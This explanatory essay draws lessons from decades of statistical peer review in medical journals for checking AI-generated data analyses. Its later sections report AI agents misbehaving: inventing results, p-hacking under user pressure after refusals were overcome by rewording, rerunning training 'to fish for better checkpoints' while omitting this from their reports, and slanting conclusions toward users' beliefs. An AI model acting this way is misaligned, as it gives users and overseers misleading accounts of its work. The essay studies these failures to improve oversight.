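# What decades of statistical peer review teach about overseeing AI-generated analysis

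## Statistical review in medical journals and the checking of AI-generated analysis

In statistical review, someone trained in statistics or research methods examines a research manuscript before a journal decides whether to publish it. This supplements ordinary peer review, in which editors send a manuscript to outside experts on its medical subject. Most of these experts have no expert training in statistics, and often the authors have none either. In *Statistical Reviewing for Medical Journals*, Altman (1998) argued that statistical errors are abundant in medicine because people with an inadequate grasp of the methods do most of the analyses, and reviewers who generally know no more then judge them.

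AI systems now carry out data analyses of the same kind. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, cite an early 2026 survey in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, including 39% of economists, regularly used AI agents that write and run code. Somebody has to decide whether the results are right. Medical journals have faced that problem for half a century, and some have run experiments on what helps.

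### One manuscript at the BMJ

The BMJ publishes the signed reviews of the papers it accepts, so an outsider can follow a manuscript through the process. One such manuscript compared the results of male and female surgeons in Japan, using national records of three types of operation for stomach and rectal cancer between 2013 and 2017. On 2 April 2022, Villanueva (2022), an associate editor, sent the authors reports from four reviewers and comments from the journal's manuscript committee.

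Donald Fry, a professor of surgery, wrote only a few lines. He saw "the usual criticisms" that apply to any study of administrative data and called the work valuable. Jamie Kirkham, a professor at the University of Manchester and a statistical editor of the journal, found the modelling simplistic. He asked whether the patients excluded for missing data resembled the rest, and why continuous measurements had been cut into categories, which loses information. He also pointed out that many of the surgeons had each performed many of the operations. Patients of one surgeon tend to fare alike because they share that surgeon's skill, so two hundred operations by one surgeon are weaker evidence about surgeons in general than two hundred operations by two hundred surgeons. An analysis that ignores this makes the result look more certain than it is.

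The reviewers' work overlapped. Another reviewer also questioned the categories, and Cherry Koh, a colorectal surgeon, noticed that the estimate of an elevenfold risk of death in one subgroup had a margin of uncertainty from 1.05 to 118. But of the four reviewers, only Kirkham raised the repeated operations.

The committee of eight, which included Kirkham, then found an error that none of the four reports had mentioned. One table gave an odds ratio (the odds of a bad outcome in one group divided by the odds in the other) of 1.28, with a confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.14. An estimate has to lie inside its own interval, so at least one of the three numbers was wrong. The decision was "Put points", which meant the authors had to revise the paper and answer each comment.

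Reviewers advise on such decisions but do not make them. At The BMJ, a team of research editors and a consulting statistician decides at a weekly meeting, as the journal explained after a public row over its rejection of a paper on weekend hospital deaths (The BMJ, 2016). Four reviewers had seen that paper twice, and three had hoped the journal would publish it. The statistician's opinion can still have considerable influence. As handling editor for a paper on redundant drug trials in China, Loder (2020) quoted the statistician's objections at length when she asked for changes, and said that several senior editors would have to approve the revision.

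Other journals arrange the steps differently. The *Annals of Internal Medicine* sends papers to statistical review only after its editors have approved them at a weekly meeting, according to a meeting report in Science Editor. Three or four papers go to review each week, with two weeks allowed for each. Hardwicke and Goodman (2020), in *How often do leading biomedical journals use statistical experts*, surveyed leading journals in 2017 and found that about a quarter sent every article to statistical review. Of the 71 journals that used statistical review for more than a tenth of their articles, 35% sought the statistical report alongside the ordinary reviewers' reports and 27% waited until the ordinary reports were in. At 72% of the 71, the statistical reviewer always or usually saw the revised version. Reviewing the revision is worthwhile because, as Altman notes, manuscripts often lack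 key information, and new problems, some of them fatal, come to light when the authors supply it.

### P-values and confidence intervals

Much of what a statistical reviewer reads concerns two quantities, and a trial that Altman discusses illustrates both. Doctors treated bleeding from swollen veins with either a drug or an injection procedure. They controlled the bleeding in 84% of patients given the drug and 90% of those given the injection.

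A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is really no effect. Here it was 0.55, so if the two treatments worked equally well, chance alone would produce a gap of six points or more in about 55 of every 100 such trials. By convention, researchers call a result "significant" when the p-value is 0.05 or less. When no effect exists, a valid test gives a significant result in no more than 5 of 100 studies. Gunsilius and colleagues stress that this guarantee holds only if the analyst chose the hypothesis before looking at the data.

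A confidence interval is a range of effects compatible with the data, built by a method that captures the true value in a fixed share of repetitions, usually 95%. For the bleeding trial it ran from −7 to 19 percentage points, so the injection might have been anywhere from 7 points worse than the drug to 19 points better. The trial report misprinted the lower end as 0 and concluded that the treatments were "equally effective". Altman objected more to the conclusion than to the misprint, because a study too small to find a difference cannot establish that there is none.

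### How the practice arose

Medical research adopted statistical methods faster than doctors learned them. In the journal *Pediatrics*, the share of papers using more than descriptive statistics quadrupled from 1952 to 1982, and by then a reader who knew only the simple methods could follow just half of the research papers.

Some journals have used statistical review since at least the 1970s, according to Hardwicke and Goodman. Schor and Karten (1966) examined 149 papers from ten journals and judged 28% of them statistically acceptable. JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association, set up a programme of statistical refereeing at about that time, according to Altman. The BMJ published checklists for its statistical referees in 1986. By the early 1990s the Lancet had added a statistical stage for papers that passed conventional review, and *The Lancet's statistical review process*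 (Gore, Jones and Thompson, 1992) summarises the reviewers' criticisms of 191 of them.

The purpose was mostly repair. Altman kept his checklists for 100 consecutive BMJ papers, leaving out controlled trials, from 1991 to 1993. He thought four of them acceptable as they stood, 89 capable of becoming so, and one beyond saving. (For the remaining six he could not tell.)

In the 1990s journals also adopted reporting guidelines, which list the items a research report must contain. Under CONSORT, published in 1996 for randomised trials, authors must state, for instance, how they assigned patients to treatments. By the end of 1997 more than 70 journals required authors to follow it, and some had them fill in a checklist showing where each item appeared in the manuscript. STROBE later did the same for observational studies. The argument for a list is that omissions are harder to notice than errors.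 But a guideline only governs what authors disclose, so they can satisfy every item while fully describing an unsuitable test.

### What an AI-generated analysis consists of

In an AI-generated analysis, an AI system chooses the methods, runs them or writes up the results, and often does all three. The usual tool is a coding agent, which is built around a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting what comes next. The model writes a command, such as one to open a data file. A second program executes the command and adds the result to the text the model reads before writing its next command. This loop continues until the model delivers a final answer. Gunsilius and colleagues call one pass through the loop a run, and the record of all its messages, commands and results a trace or log.

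In one of their own runs, they gave an agent survey data on 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, which the economists Card and Krueger collected for a 1994 study of a rise in New Jersey's minimum wage. They asked it to compare the change in employment in the two states and report the most statistically compelling finding it could justify. It reported that the rise had added 2.97 employees per restaurant (p = 0.025).

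Getting from the data to that number took a series of choices. Employment can mean a headcount or full-time equivalents, with or without managers. Some restaurants dropped out before the second survey, and an analyst can discard or recode them. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the exercise some 3,000 times on random subsets of the restaurants, nearly all the agents began by inspecting the data, and 98% had run some analysis before they saved any script. The agents then saved a script, ran some checks and wrote a report, though about a quarter went back and edited the script after starting on the report.

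### Checking the answer and checking the steps

A checker (a person, a program or another AI system) can examine such an analysis at either of two points. Outcome checking covers only the final results. For example, in DA-Code, a test of data-science agents that *Counsel* (2026) describes, software runs the agent's code and compares the resulting tables, charts and model outputs with answers that the test's designers already have. This is fast and objective, but it requires a known answer, which researchers don't have.

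Step-level verification means judging each step separately. For the minimum-wage run, the checker would examine whether the agent loaded all the restaurants, how it handled those that dropped out, and whether it chose a measure of employment before or after seeing which measure gave the smallest p-value. The checker can be a human or an AI system, such as a process reward model, which is trained to score each step of another model's reasoning.

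Checking an analysis's result and checking how it was produced can lead to different verdicts. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave AI agents a dataset and a hypothesis and collected their code and reports. In pilot runs, some agents wrote confident reports around results they had invented. Others skipped the data and recalled the published finding from their training. An agent that recalled the finding could well state the accepted answer and pass an outcome check, but its transcript would contain no calculation that leads to the number. Bertran and colleagues therefore had a separate AI auditor read the full transcript of every run, including code and intermediate output.

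Journal reviewers fall between these two positions. They have no answer key, so they can check outcomes only for contradictions, like the odds ratio outside its interval. They usually examine the steps through the authors' description, which is written afterwards and often incomplete. When reviewing the surgeons paper, Kirkham had to ask which models had been fitted and how the variables had been chosen.

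### Measuring a checker

Three more terms describe how well a checker does. Suppose an analysis has 50 steps, 10 of them wrong, and a checker flags 12 steps, 8 of which are wrong.

- Sensitivity is the share of real errors that the checker flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of correct items that the checker leaves alone: 36 of 40, or 90%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are real errors: 8 of 12, or 67%.

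Precision can mislead because it depends on how common errors are. If the same checker reviews 1,000 steps containing the same 10 errors, it still finds 8 but also flags 99 correct steps, so its precision falls to about 7%. With so many false alarms, whoever has to follow up the flags will soon stop reading them.

Calculating any of these figures requires knowing where the errors are. Nobody knows that for certain in a real manuscript, so some researchers deliberately put errors into a document (seeded errors) and count how many the reviewers find.

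### Where the comparison holds and where it may fail

Statistical reviewers at journals and people checking AI-generated analysis both have to judge, from a record, work they did not do. The record may be persuasive but wrong, their time is limited, and the person or system that produced the record has already settled on a conclusion. These similarities are enough to make the journals' experience worth studying. But the journals' experiments tested people reading manuscripts by other people, so any lesson for AI-generated analysis is an inference until someone tests it on that kind of analysis.

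The analogy's most obvious weakness is volume. Bertran and colleagues collected 4,946 runs, each limited to 60 minutes. At the *Annals*' rate of four papers a week, statistical review of that many analyses would take almost 24 years. A practice that works when a trained person can spend hours on each paper may offer little beyond advice on which analyses to examine when someone receives hundreds a day.

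AI-generated analysis has one advantage for reviewers, which is that a log can hold every command the agent issued and every result it got back, including regressions it ran but left out of the report. No journal reviewer gets a comparable record from human authors. However, the log may not explain why the agent issued those commands. The GPT models in the minimum-wage exercise returned only summaries of their internal reasoning, and Gunsilius and colleagues expect that most of the weighing of one analysis against another took place in the hidden part.

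An AI author can also restart an analysis from scratch any number of times. A checker can routinely rerun it on slightly different data to see whether it picks the same method when the results look less favourable. An editor can't do this with a research team, which remembers its first analysis. Gunsilius and colleagues base their method for detecting selective analysis on such reruns. However, a user can also rerun the agent until it gives a welcome answer and report only that one. And because a model keeps no memory between runs, an agent can repeat a mistake that a checker has already caught unless someone changes its instructions.

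Findings about AI systems also go out of date quickly. In an earlier experiment, AI agents slanted an analysis of immigration and support for welfare towards whatever political persona the researchers assigned them. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced the effect with the model from that experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not with two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna.

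## The errors to look for, and how many ordinary reviewers find

Altman sorted the faults he met as a reviewer into those of design, analysis, presentation and interpretation. Within each group he separated definite errors from matters of judgement, on which competent statisticians may disagree, and from poor reporting, where authors omit something or state it badly.

| | Definite error | Matter of judgement | Poor reporting |
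|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Choosing an unsuitable comparison group | Is the sample large enough? | Not saying how the researchers randomised patients |
| Analysis | Counting the wrong unit | Should the authors adjust for other differences between the groups? | Not naming all the methods used |
| Presentation | Giving results only as p-values | Would a figure be clearer than a table? | Tables that do not add up |
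| Interpretation | Inferring a cause from an association alone | How should the authors handle many outcomes or time points? | Discussing analyses that the paper does not contain |

Altman had reservations about these columns. Treating paired measurements as unrelated is normally a definite error, but it may do no harm if researchers match each sick newborn with the next baby born in the same hospital, because the two babies have little in common. The columns also don't rank errors by importance. Even a missing sentence about randomisation can matter, because trials whose reports do not describe how the researchers kept upcoming treatment assignments hidden tend to show larger treatment effects.

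### Errors of design and analysis

Design errors are usually the worst to find late, because no reanalysis can supply a comparison group that the researchers never recruited. One of Altman's examples is a study of left-handedness in breast cancer patients. The youngest person in its comparison group was as old as the average patient, and the two groups came from different regions. Another is using a crossover trial, in which every patient receives both treatments in turn, for a condition that treatment can cure. In an infertility trial, a woman who conceives during the first treatment no longer needs the second. A third is forgetting regression to the mean. People who join a study because their blood pressure was unusually high will on average have a lower reading next time, treated or not, and without a comparison group, researchers will credit the drug with that drop.

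One error of analysis is using the wrong unit. Altman quotes the statistician Andersen on a trial that counted legs in some places and patients in others, so that after a year 22% of the patients had apparently died but "only 16 per cent of the legs".

Suppose 100 patients each have the same treatment on both legs, and a patient's two legs always do equally well. The trial then has 100 independent observations, but an analyst who counts legs treats it as having 200. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically strays by chance, shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so the analyst's figure is too small by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. A difference normally has to reach 1.96 standard errors to count as significant at the 5% level. Here it needs only 1.96 / 1.41 = 1.39 true standard errors, and chance alone produces a difference that large in about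 17 of 100 trials instead of 5. In practice, a patient's two legs don't always do equally well, so the inflation is usually smaller. Kirkham's objection to the paper on Japanese surgeons, that many operations shared one surgeon, concerned the same error.

Comparing p-values is harder to spot because it reads naturally. Suppose patients on a drug improve significantly (p = 0.04), patients on a placebo do not (p = 0.06), and the authors conclude that the drug works. The two groups may have improved by almost the same amount, so the authors needed a single test of the difference between them. Altman thought inferences from comparing p-values were "(almost?) never justified" and would not let one pass.

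### Errors of presentation as clues

Presentation errors rarely change a conclusion, but they can be a sign of careless analysis. Altman had seen an average length of pregnancy given as 40 weeks and 5.68 days, where the last decimal place stands for about 15 minutes. Authors who write that have probably copied the number from a computer printout without thinking, and he took such signs as a warning of serious errors elsewhere. Andersen found a paper that compared patients before an intestinal bypass operation and two years after it. Its results included a highly significant increase in age of about two years, along with a highly significant fall in weight and no significant change in height.

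This clue may not work for AI-generated analysis. A language model can produce tidy tables and sensible rounding even when the analysis is unsound, so a checker who relies on sloppiness to spot errors could be falsely reassured by neat presentation.

### Twenty outcomes and one finding

In the trial of treatments for bleeding veins, the researchers made a classic error of interpretation by taking a non-significant difference as proof of equality. Altman's other main example shows the opposite error, reading too much into a significant difference. Newnham and colleagues randomly assigned pregnant women to routine or intensive ultrasound scanning and found significantly more babies of low birthweight in the intensive group, although average birthweight hardly differed. Low birthweight was not among the trial's main outcomes, and it was the only one of more than 20 variables that differed significantly.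 The researchers still gave most of their discussion to it.

How surprising is one significant result among 20? If scanning has no effect at all, each test at the 5% level has a 0.95 chance of correctly coming out non-significant. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 do so is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

The chance of at least one false positive is therefore 1 − 0.36, or 64%. The most likely number of false positives is one, at about 38%, which is slightly more likely than none. Outcomes in a real pregnancy trial overlap (a baby born early is usually also light), so the tests are not independent and the true chance of at least one false positive was probably below 64%. It would still be far above the 5% that a reader assumes when they see one significant p-value.

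The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a result would need a p-value below 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, which brings the chance of any false positive back to just under 5%. The correction also makes real effects harder to detect, and Altman considered whether to use it one of the difficult judgements. He was firmer that researchers should label a finding they noticed only after looking at the data as exploratory, a hypothesis for another study to test. He also dismissed the argument that the birthweight result was biologically plausible, on the grounds that doctors can find a plausible explanation for anything.

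A reviewer can apply any of this only if they know how many tests were run. Newnham and colleagues disclosed that number. If they had reported only birthweight, the same p-value would have looked like reasonable evidence, and nothing in the manuscript would have revealed the problem. A reviewer can get the count from an AI agent's log, but only for the runs that the user shares.

### How common the errors were

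Gore, Jones and Rytter (1977), in *Misuse of statistical methods*, examined 13 consecutive issues of the BMJ from early 1976 and found 62 full reports that included statistical analysis. Of these, 32 contained statistical errors, and 18 had fairly serious faults. In five, the summary made a claim that was not supported when the data were re-examined. About half the papers therefore had errors, but only about one in twelve had an unsupported claim in its summary. A count of errors that ignores their severity is a poor guide to how many conclusions are wrong.

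Altman listed 13 such audits, published between 1966 and 1996. The share of papers they judged acceptable ranged from 10% to 61%, with little or no sign of improvement over time. Authors had meanwhile taken up more complex methods, which brought new kinds of mistakes, many impossible to detect in a published paper. Altman advised against averaging the percentages because the auditors differed on what counts as an error. The audits are also old, so their percentages should not be read as today's error rate.

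Altman's own checklists for 100 BMJ submissions are more useful because they give more detail. He found the presentation unsatisfactory in 86. None reported calculating how large a sample was needed, though he considered this relevant in 63. He judged the statistical analyses appropriate in 41 papers and inappropriate in 22, and marked the other 37 "unclear".

The middle column may be the most important one. "Unclear" meant that the manuscript gave too little information for an experienced statistician to judge the analysis, not that the analysis was borderline. This is unsurprising, since 53 of the 100 papers described their methods inadequately. The number of papers with inappropriate analyses could therefore have been anything from 22 to 59. Altman could not tell whether the design was suitable in 25 papers, or whether the conclusions were justified in 49.

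When a paper leaves out the information needed to check for an error, a checker who can answer only yes or no will most likely record "no error found". If "cannot tell" is a separate verdict, the editor can see that information is missing and ask the authors for it.

### Experiments with seeded errors

Audits show which errors exist, but only experiments with seeded errors show how many of them reviewers catch.

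Two teams published such experiments in 1998. Godlee and colleagues, in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, altered a paper that the BMJ was about to publish so that it contained eight weaknesses. The 221 reviewers who responded commented on an average of two. Knowing the authors' names or having to sign their reviews made little difference. Baxt and colleagues, in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, invented a trial of a heart drug for migraine, put 10 major and 13 minor errors into it, and sent it to the reviewers of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The 203 who replied found about a third of the major errors, and 68% did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions.

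The largest experiment followed at the BMJ. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) took three published trials of ways to organise clinical work, disguised their origin, and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. They chose topics general enough for any medical reviewer to follow. The 607 reviewers knew the papers were part of a study and received them one at a time over most of a year.

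Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) later analysed the same reviews in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%). Individual reviewers varied a good deal. The critique *Keep calm and carry on* cites a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper.

In each of the three papers, reviewers reported biased randomisation more often than any other error. Schroter and colleagues warned editors that reviewers were likely to miss errors, particularly those concerning the context of a study. This may be because medical researchers learn to look for randomisation as soon as they open a trial report, but nothing prompts them to ask whether the trial made sense in the first place.

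Journals seldom rely on one reviewer, but adding reviewers helps less than simple arithmetic suggests, because reviewers tend to notice the same errors. If each found 30% of the errors, and every error were equally easy to notice, two reviewers would together find 51% and three would find 66%. But when most reviewers notice problems with the randomisation and few notice problems with the context, a third reviewer mostly repeats what the first two wrote.

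### What the counts leave out

A reviewer who reports few of the errors has not necessarily been fooled. In a 2015 letter to Times Higher Education, Trisha Greenhalgh recalled reviewing a BMJ paper without knowing that eight errors had been planted in it. She told the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three fatal flaws, and offered to look more closely if they wanted a fuller list. She would have scored three out of eight, although her advice was right.

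Early stopping probably doesn't explain most of the shortfall. Reviewers who stop early have already seen enough to reject the paper, so early stopping should lower the error counts of those who recommended rejection. But those reviewers found more errors than the ones who would have let the papers through. In the BMJ experiment, over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had identified the biased randomisation, against fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it. In the migraine experiment, reviewers who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors, and those who recommended acceptance found 17%.

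That pattern could also mean that reviewers who dislike a paper look harder for faults. A trial by Emerson and colleagues gives this some support. They sent 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a paper, which differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. According to *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, the reviewers detected more errors in the no-difference version and rated the methods higher in the positive version, though the methods were the same. If people checking AI-generated analysis behave the same way, which this evidence doesn't show, they will check the results they hoped for least carefully.

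The experiments also provide almost no information on false alarms. The researchers counted how many planted errors each reviewer caught but not how many sound passages the reviewer criticised, so a reviewer who objected to everything would have scored very well. The figures therefore measure sensitivity, but not specificity or precision.

### Whether short training helps

The BMJ experiment was designed to test reviewer training. After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a full-day workshop on what editors want and how to appraise a trial, a second group got the same material to study on their own, and a control group got neither. Most of the trained reviewers expected their reviews to improve.

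On the second paper, two to three months later, they had improved a little. The self-taught group found 3.14 major errors and the workshop group 2.96, against 2.13 in the control group. On the third paper, about six months after that, the figures were 3.37, 3.18 and 2.71. The gap had narrowed and was no longer statistically significant after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for the reviewers' starting scores and for multiple comparisons.

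This does not prove that the benefit was zero, and reading it that way would be the kind of mistake Altman describes. The untrained reviewers found more errors than before, while the trained reviewers found no fewer. Because the second and third papers were different, nobody can say whether the untrained reviewers had learned from practice or had an easier paper.

Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a 2023 review by an organisation that collects and grades medical evidence, estimates that trained reviewers find 0.55 more of nine major errors than untrained reviewers (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.90). This is probably not independent confirmation of a small lasting effect. Only one of the ten randomised trials in the review measured error detection, and its figures (3.25 errors with training, 2.7 without, 418 reviewers) match the third paper of the BMJ experiment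 with the two trained groups combined. Cochrane rated the certainty of this evidence as low. Even with training, the average reviewer missed more than five of the nine errors.

Training had a more durable effect on verdicts. Of the self-taught group, 92% recommended rejecting the second paper and 91% the third, compared with 76% and 74% of the control group. All three papers were bad enough to deserve rejection, so we can't tell from the experiment whether training made reviewers more discerning or harsher. Anyone who tests checkers with seeded errors should therefore include some sound analyses.

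### Contradictions in plain sight

Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, tested how well people detect simple, non-technical errors. They used a real published study of stem cell treatment for heart failure that contained 39 discrepancies, meaning pairs of statements or results that cannot both be true. In one table, a measure of oxygen use went from 1546 to 1539, a fall of 7, but the paper gave the change as −29.3. The paper also reported that 18.1% of a group of 200 patients had a certain condition, which is impossible because each patient makes up 0.5% of the group.

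Cole and colleagues asked 260 people to examine the tables and figures for discrepancies. There were 39 to find, so the readers had 10,140 chances to spot one (260 × 39), and they spotted 474, or 4.7%. Most readers (62%) found none. Even the easiest discrepancy, a difference between the groups at the start of the study, was missed by 82% of them, and nobody noticed that the paper implied a patient had scored −24.8 on a scale with no negative values.

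Half of the readers were medical students, and the typical reader who reported a time spent about 20 minutes, so this was not a test of professional reviewers. But experience helped only a little. Readers who had published research and spent at least the median time found just 11.5% of the discrepancies. How readers spent their time may matter more. Only 30% later said they had searched both of the main tables for discrepancies. Many of the others compared the two treatment groups or looked for conclusions, as people ordinarily do when reading a paper, although Cole and colleagues had asked them to do something else.

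### The missing test of statisticians

Most participants in each of these experiments were ordinary reviewers and readers. Some of the BMJ's reviewers had postgraduate training in statistics, and Schroter and colleagues balanced them across the three groups, but they were testing the effect of reviewer training, not comparing statisticians with other reviewers. No seeded-error experiment on statistical reviewers appears to exist. The figure of roughly three errors in nine therefore does not show how many a specialist would find. The evidence about specialists comes mainly from comparing manuscripts before and after statistical review.

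## The errors AI systems make when they analyse data

There appears to be no audit of AI-generated analyses comparable to Altman's checklists for 100 BMJ papers. The evidence comes from experiments in which researchers give AI systems data and a question, then examine the results. Most of these experiments use social surveys or machine-learning tasks, not clinical trials. Error rates go out of date quickly, so kinds of error that recur across several generations of models deserve more attention than any single error rate.

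### Calculation and presentation

AI agents seldom get the arithmetic wrong, because statistical software does it for them. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) asked two agents, Claude Code running Opus 4.7 and Codex running GPT-5.5, to reproduce 72 estimates from a 2014 study of immigration and support for social policy. Given the study's original code, both matched the published numbers exactly. One significance marker did not match, because the 2014 study had printed two stars beside a result that qualified for only one.

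When the agents had only a description of the methods and not the code, exact matches became rare. Claude Code got the direction and significance right for 69% of the estimates and Codex for 78%. Much of the remaining disagreement came from details that the study had never published. One income variable, for instance, recorded people who had not answered as 999,996, and neither the paper nor its supplement explained how to treat them, so an agent could guess differently from the original researchers without miscalculating anything.

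Presentation has improved too. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-drawing task from its tests because the model Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. However, when asked to design a graphic in Epoch's house style, the same model included too much information. After using its successor, Fable 5.2, Mollick (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors or invented facts, though this is one experienced user's impression. Nobody appears to have counted misnamed tests or inconsistent tables in the work of current models, so we can only infer from signs like these that such errors are rare.

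### Valid code and the wrong test

An analysis can run without errors and still use an unsuitable method. *Fisher-R1* (2026), a paper on training agents to test hypotheses, gives the example of a dataset where a few extreme points produce a highly significant association in a standard linear analysis, while a rank-based test finds none.

Ordinary and rank-based correlations can differ greatly on the same data. Suppose two blood measurements are unrelated in nine patients, and a tenth patient lies ten standard deviations above the others on both. The ordinary correlation across all ten is about 0.91 (p < 0.001). A rank-based test uses only the order of the patients, so the tenth counts simply as the highest, and the correlation is about 0.27 (p ≈ 0.45). Both tests take one line of code and run without an error message.

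Many benchmarks for data-analysis agents would miss this because they give credit for a plausible answer or code that runs. *Fisher-R1* therefore introduces P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks on real scientific data. In each task, the agent must choose a statistical test, run it, report the p-value and draw a conclusion. P-Bench scores both the p-value and the conclusion, so an agent can't pass just by writing code that runs.

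Bertran and colleagues had agents work on three questions: whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and whether people who watch more television news hold more consistent political views. They told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate, which removed one source of confusion, but a third of the 4,946 runs still failed the AI auditor's check. The reasons they list include invented results, estimates of the wrong quantity and missing measures of uncertainty.

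The failure rate depended heavily on the request. Some agents received a neutral request, some were asked to look for analyses that supported the hypothesis within conventional practice, and some were explicitly encouraged to p-hack, meaning to try different analyses until one gave a significant result.

| Share of runs that failed the audit | Neutral request | Look for support | Encouraged to p-hack |
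|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 41% | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 39% | 32% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19% | 33% | 57% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 29% | 82% | 84% |

All four models date from 2025, so the percentages no longer describe the best systems. But the model with the fewest failures under a neutral request failed about eight times as often when the user wanted a particular answer. So a checker who knows which model did the work should also ask for the prompt.

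### Design and interpretation at Epoch AI

An AI agent usually analyses data that someone else collected, so the worst design errors on Altman's list, such as an unsuitable comparison group, happen before it starts. Agents that run their own experiments can also make design errors, as Epoch AI saw when testing models on its staff's work.

In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, which included writing short research reports, building interactive data tools and planning research projects. Each model received a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get, and had one attempt without human help. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the leading models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. They did worse at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results.

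One task was to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text those models could produce, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. In Altman's terms, this is a design error followed by an error of interpretation. The second did more damage, because anyone who noticed the missing answers could have raised the limit and started again.

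Graders held the work to the same standards as that of Epoch's employees and scored it by the share of requirements it met. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that the models are two-thirds of the way to automation, since they may have met the easier requirements. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

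A second round followed in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. When graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached the level of a paid contractor at analysing a data centre.

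Hong describes mostly errors of judgement in the research tasks. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had difficulty picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to let a model decide alone whether its analysis is finished. Epoch's tasks are few and come from one organisation, so the scores may not carry over to medical statistics. Still, a reviewer who checks a summary line by line can miss that it leaves out the main finding, because every statement in it may be true.

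### Searching for significance

P-hacking used to take an analyst hours, and an AI agent saves most of that time. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes agents that help people analyse A/B tests, which are randomised experiments comparing versions of a product. Some users asked the agent whether a result was significant in any seven-day period. Another noticed that a result became significant without a particular date and asked for valid reasons to remove that date. Such requests occasionally succeeded.

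If a test runs for 28 days and the new version has no effect, a user who checks each of the four weeks separately has about a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of finding at least one significant result. Searching all 22 seven-day periods within the 28 days raises the chance further, even though the periods overlap. The team behind the agents now audits finished sessions for such searches, for exclusions that users add after seeing the results, and for experiments that users extend in the hope of reaching significance.

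Models sometimes refuse to p-hack, but the A/B-testing paper cites concurrent work by Asher and colleagues in which rewording the request overcame coding agents' refusals. A request for "valid reasons" to exclude a date sounds like ordinary care with data, and in some cases it would be.

AI agents can also search for a favourable result without being asked to. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a training technique for AI models that would beat a strong existing method. When they made little progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the random differences between runs.

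If a worthless technique's score varies normally from run to run, the best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the technique's true level. Both models wrote in their transcripts that the reruns would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model in training). Fable 5's final report mentioned the reruns only in passing and for some of the measures, and Sol's did not mention them. Owen and Bye could not tell how far this was deliberate cheating. Newer versions of both models have since appeared. Nobody had asked for a significant p-value here, and a target that was hard to reach seems to have been enough to prompt the reruns.

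An agent can sometimes give users the conclusion they want without changing its estimates. Alizadeh and colleagues had agents test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already analysed with the same data. In 10% of runs with a neutral prompt, Claude Code judged that the hypothesis was supported. This rose to 90% when it was instructed to select results that supported the hypothesis, although the estimates were essentially the same.

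The difference lay in the last step, turning dozens of estimates into a verdict. An analyst needs a rule for this, for example that the hypothesis counts as supported if at least four of six main estimates are negative and significant. Alizadeh and colleagues found that the agent had left out its rule rather than loosened it, so it could base a verdict on whichever results fitted. A checker who recomputed every estimate would have found them all correct. The obvious remedy is to set the rule in writing before the agent sees any data and check the verdict against it afterwards.

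### Opposite conclusions from the same data

Most users don't ask for a particular result, but they may reveal their beliefs to the agent. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) tested whether that is enough to change the result. It covered coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, gut bacteria and body weight, and immigration, the experiment that Gunsilius and colleagues later repeated. Each agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, received a short paragraph stating a belief about the question and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. It then fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and chose one of the 100 as its final report. Each question had 20 agents for each of two opposing beliefs.

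In all four subjects, the agents' conclusions leaned towards the beliefs they had been given. On immigration, the gap between the two sides was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. Miao and colleagues then shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes to welfare. A smaller gap remained, which must have come from the agents' choices because there was no real effect to find.

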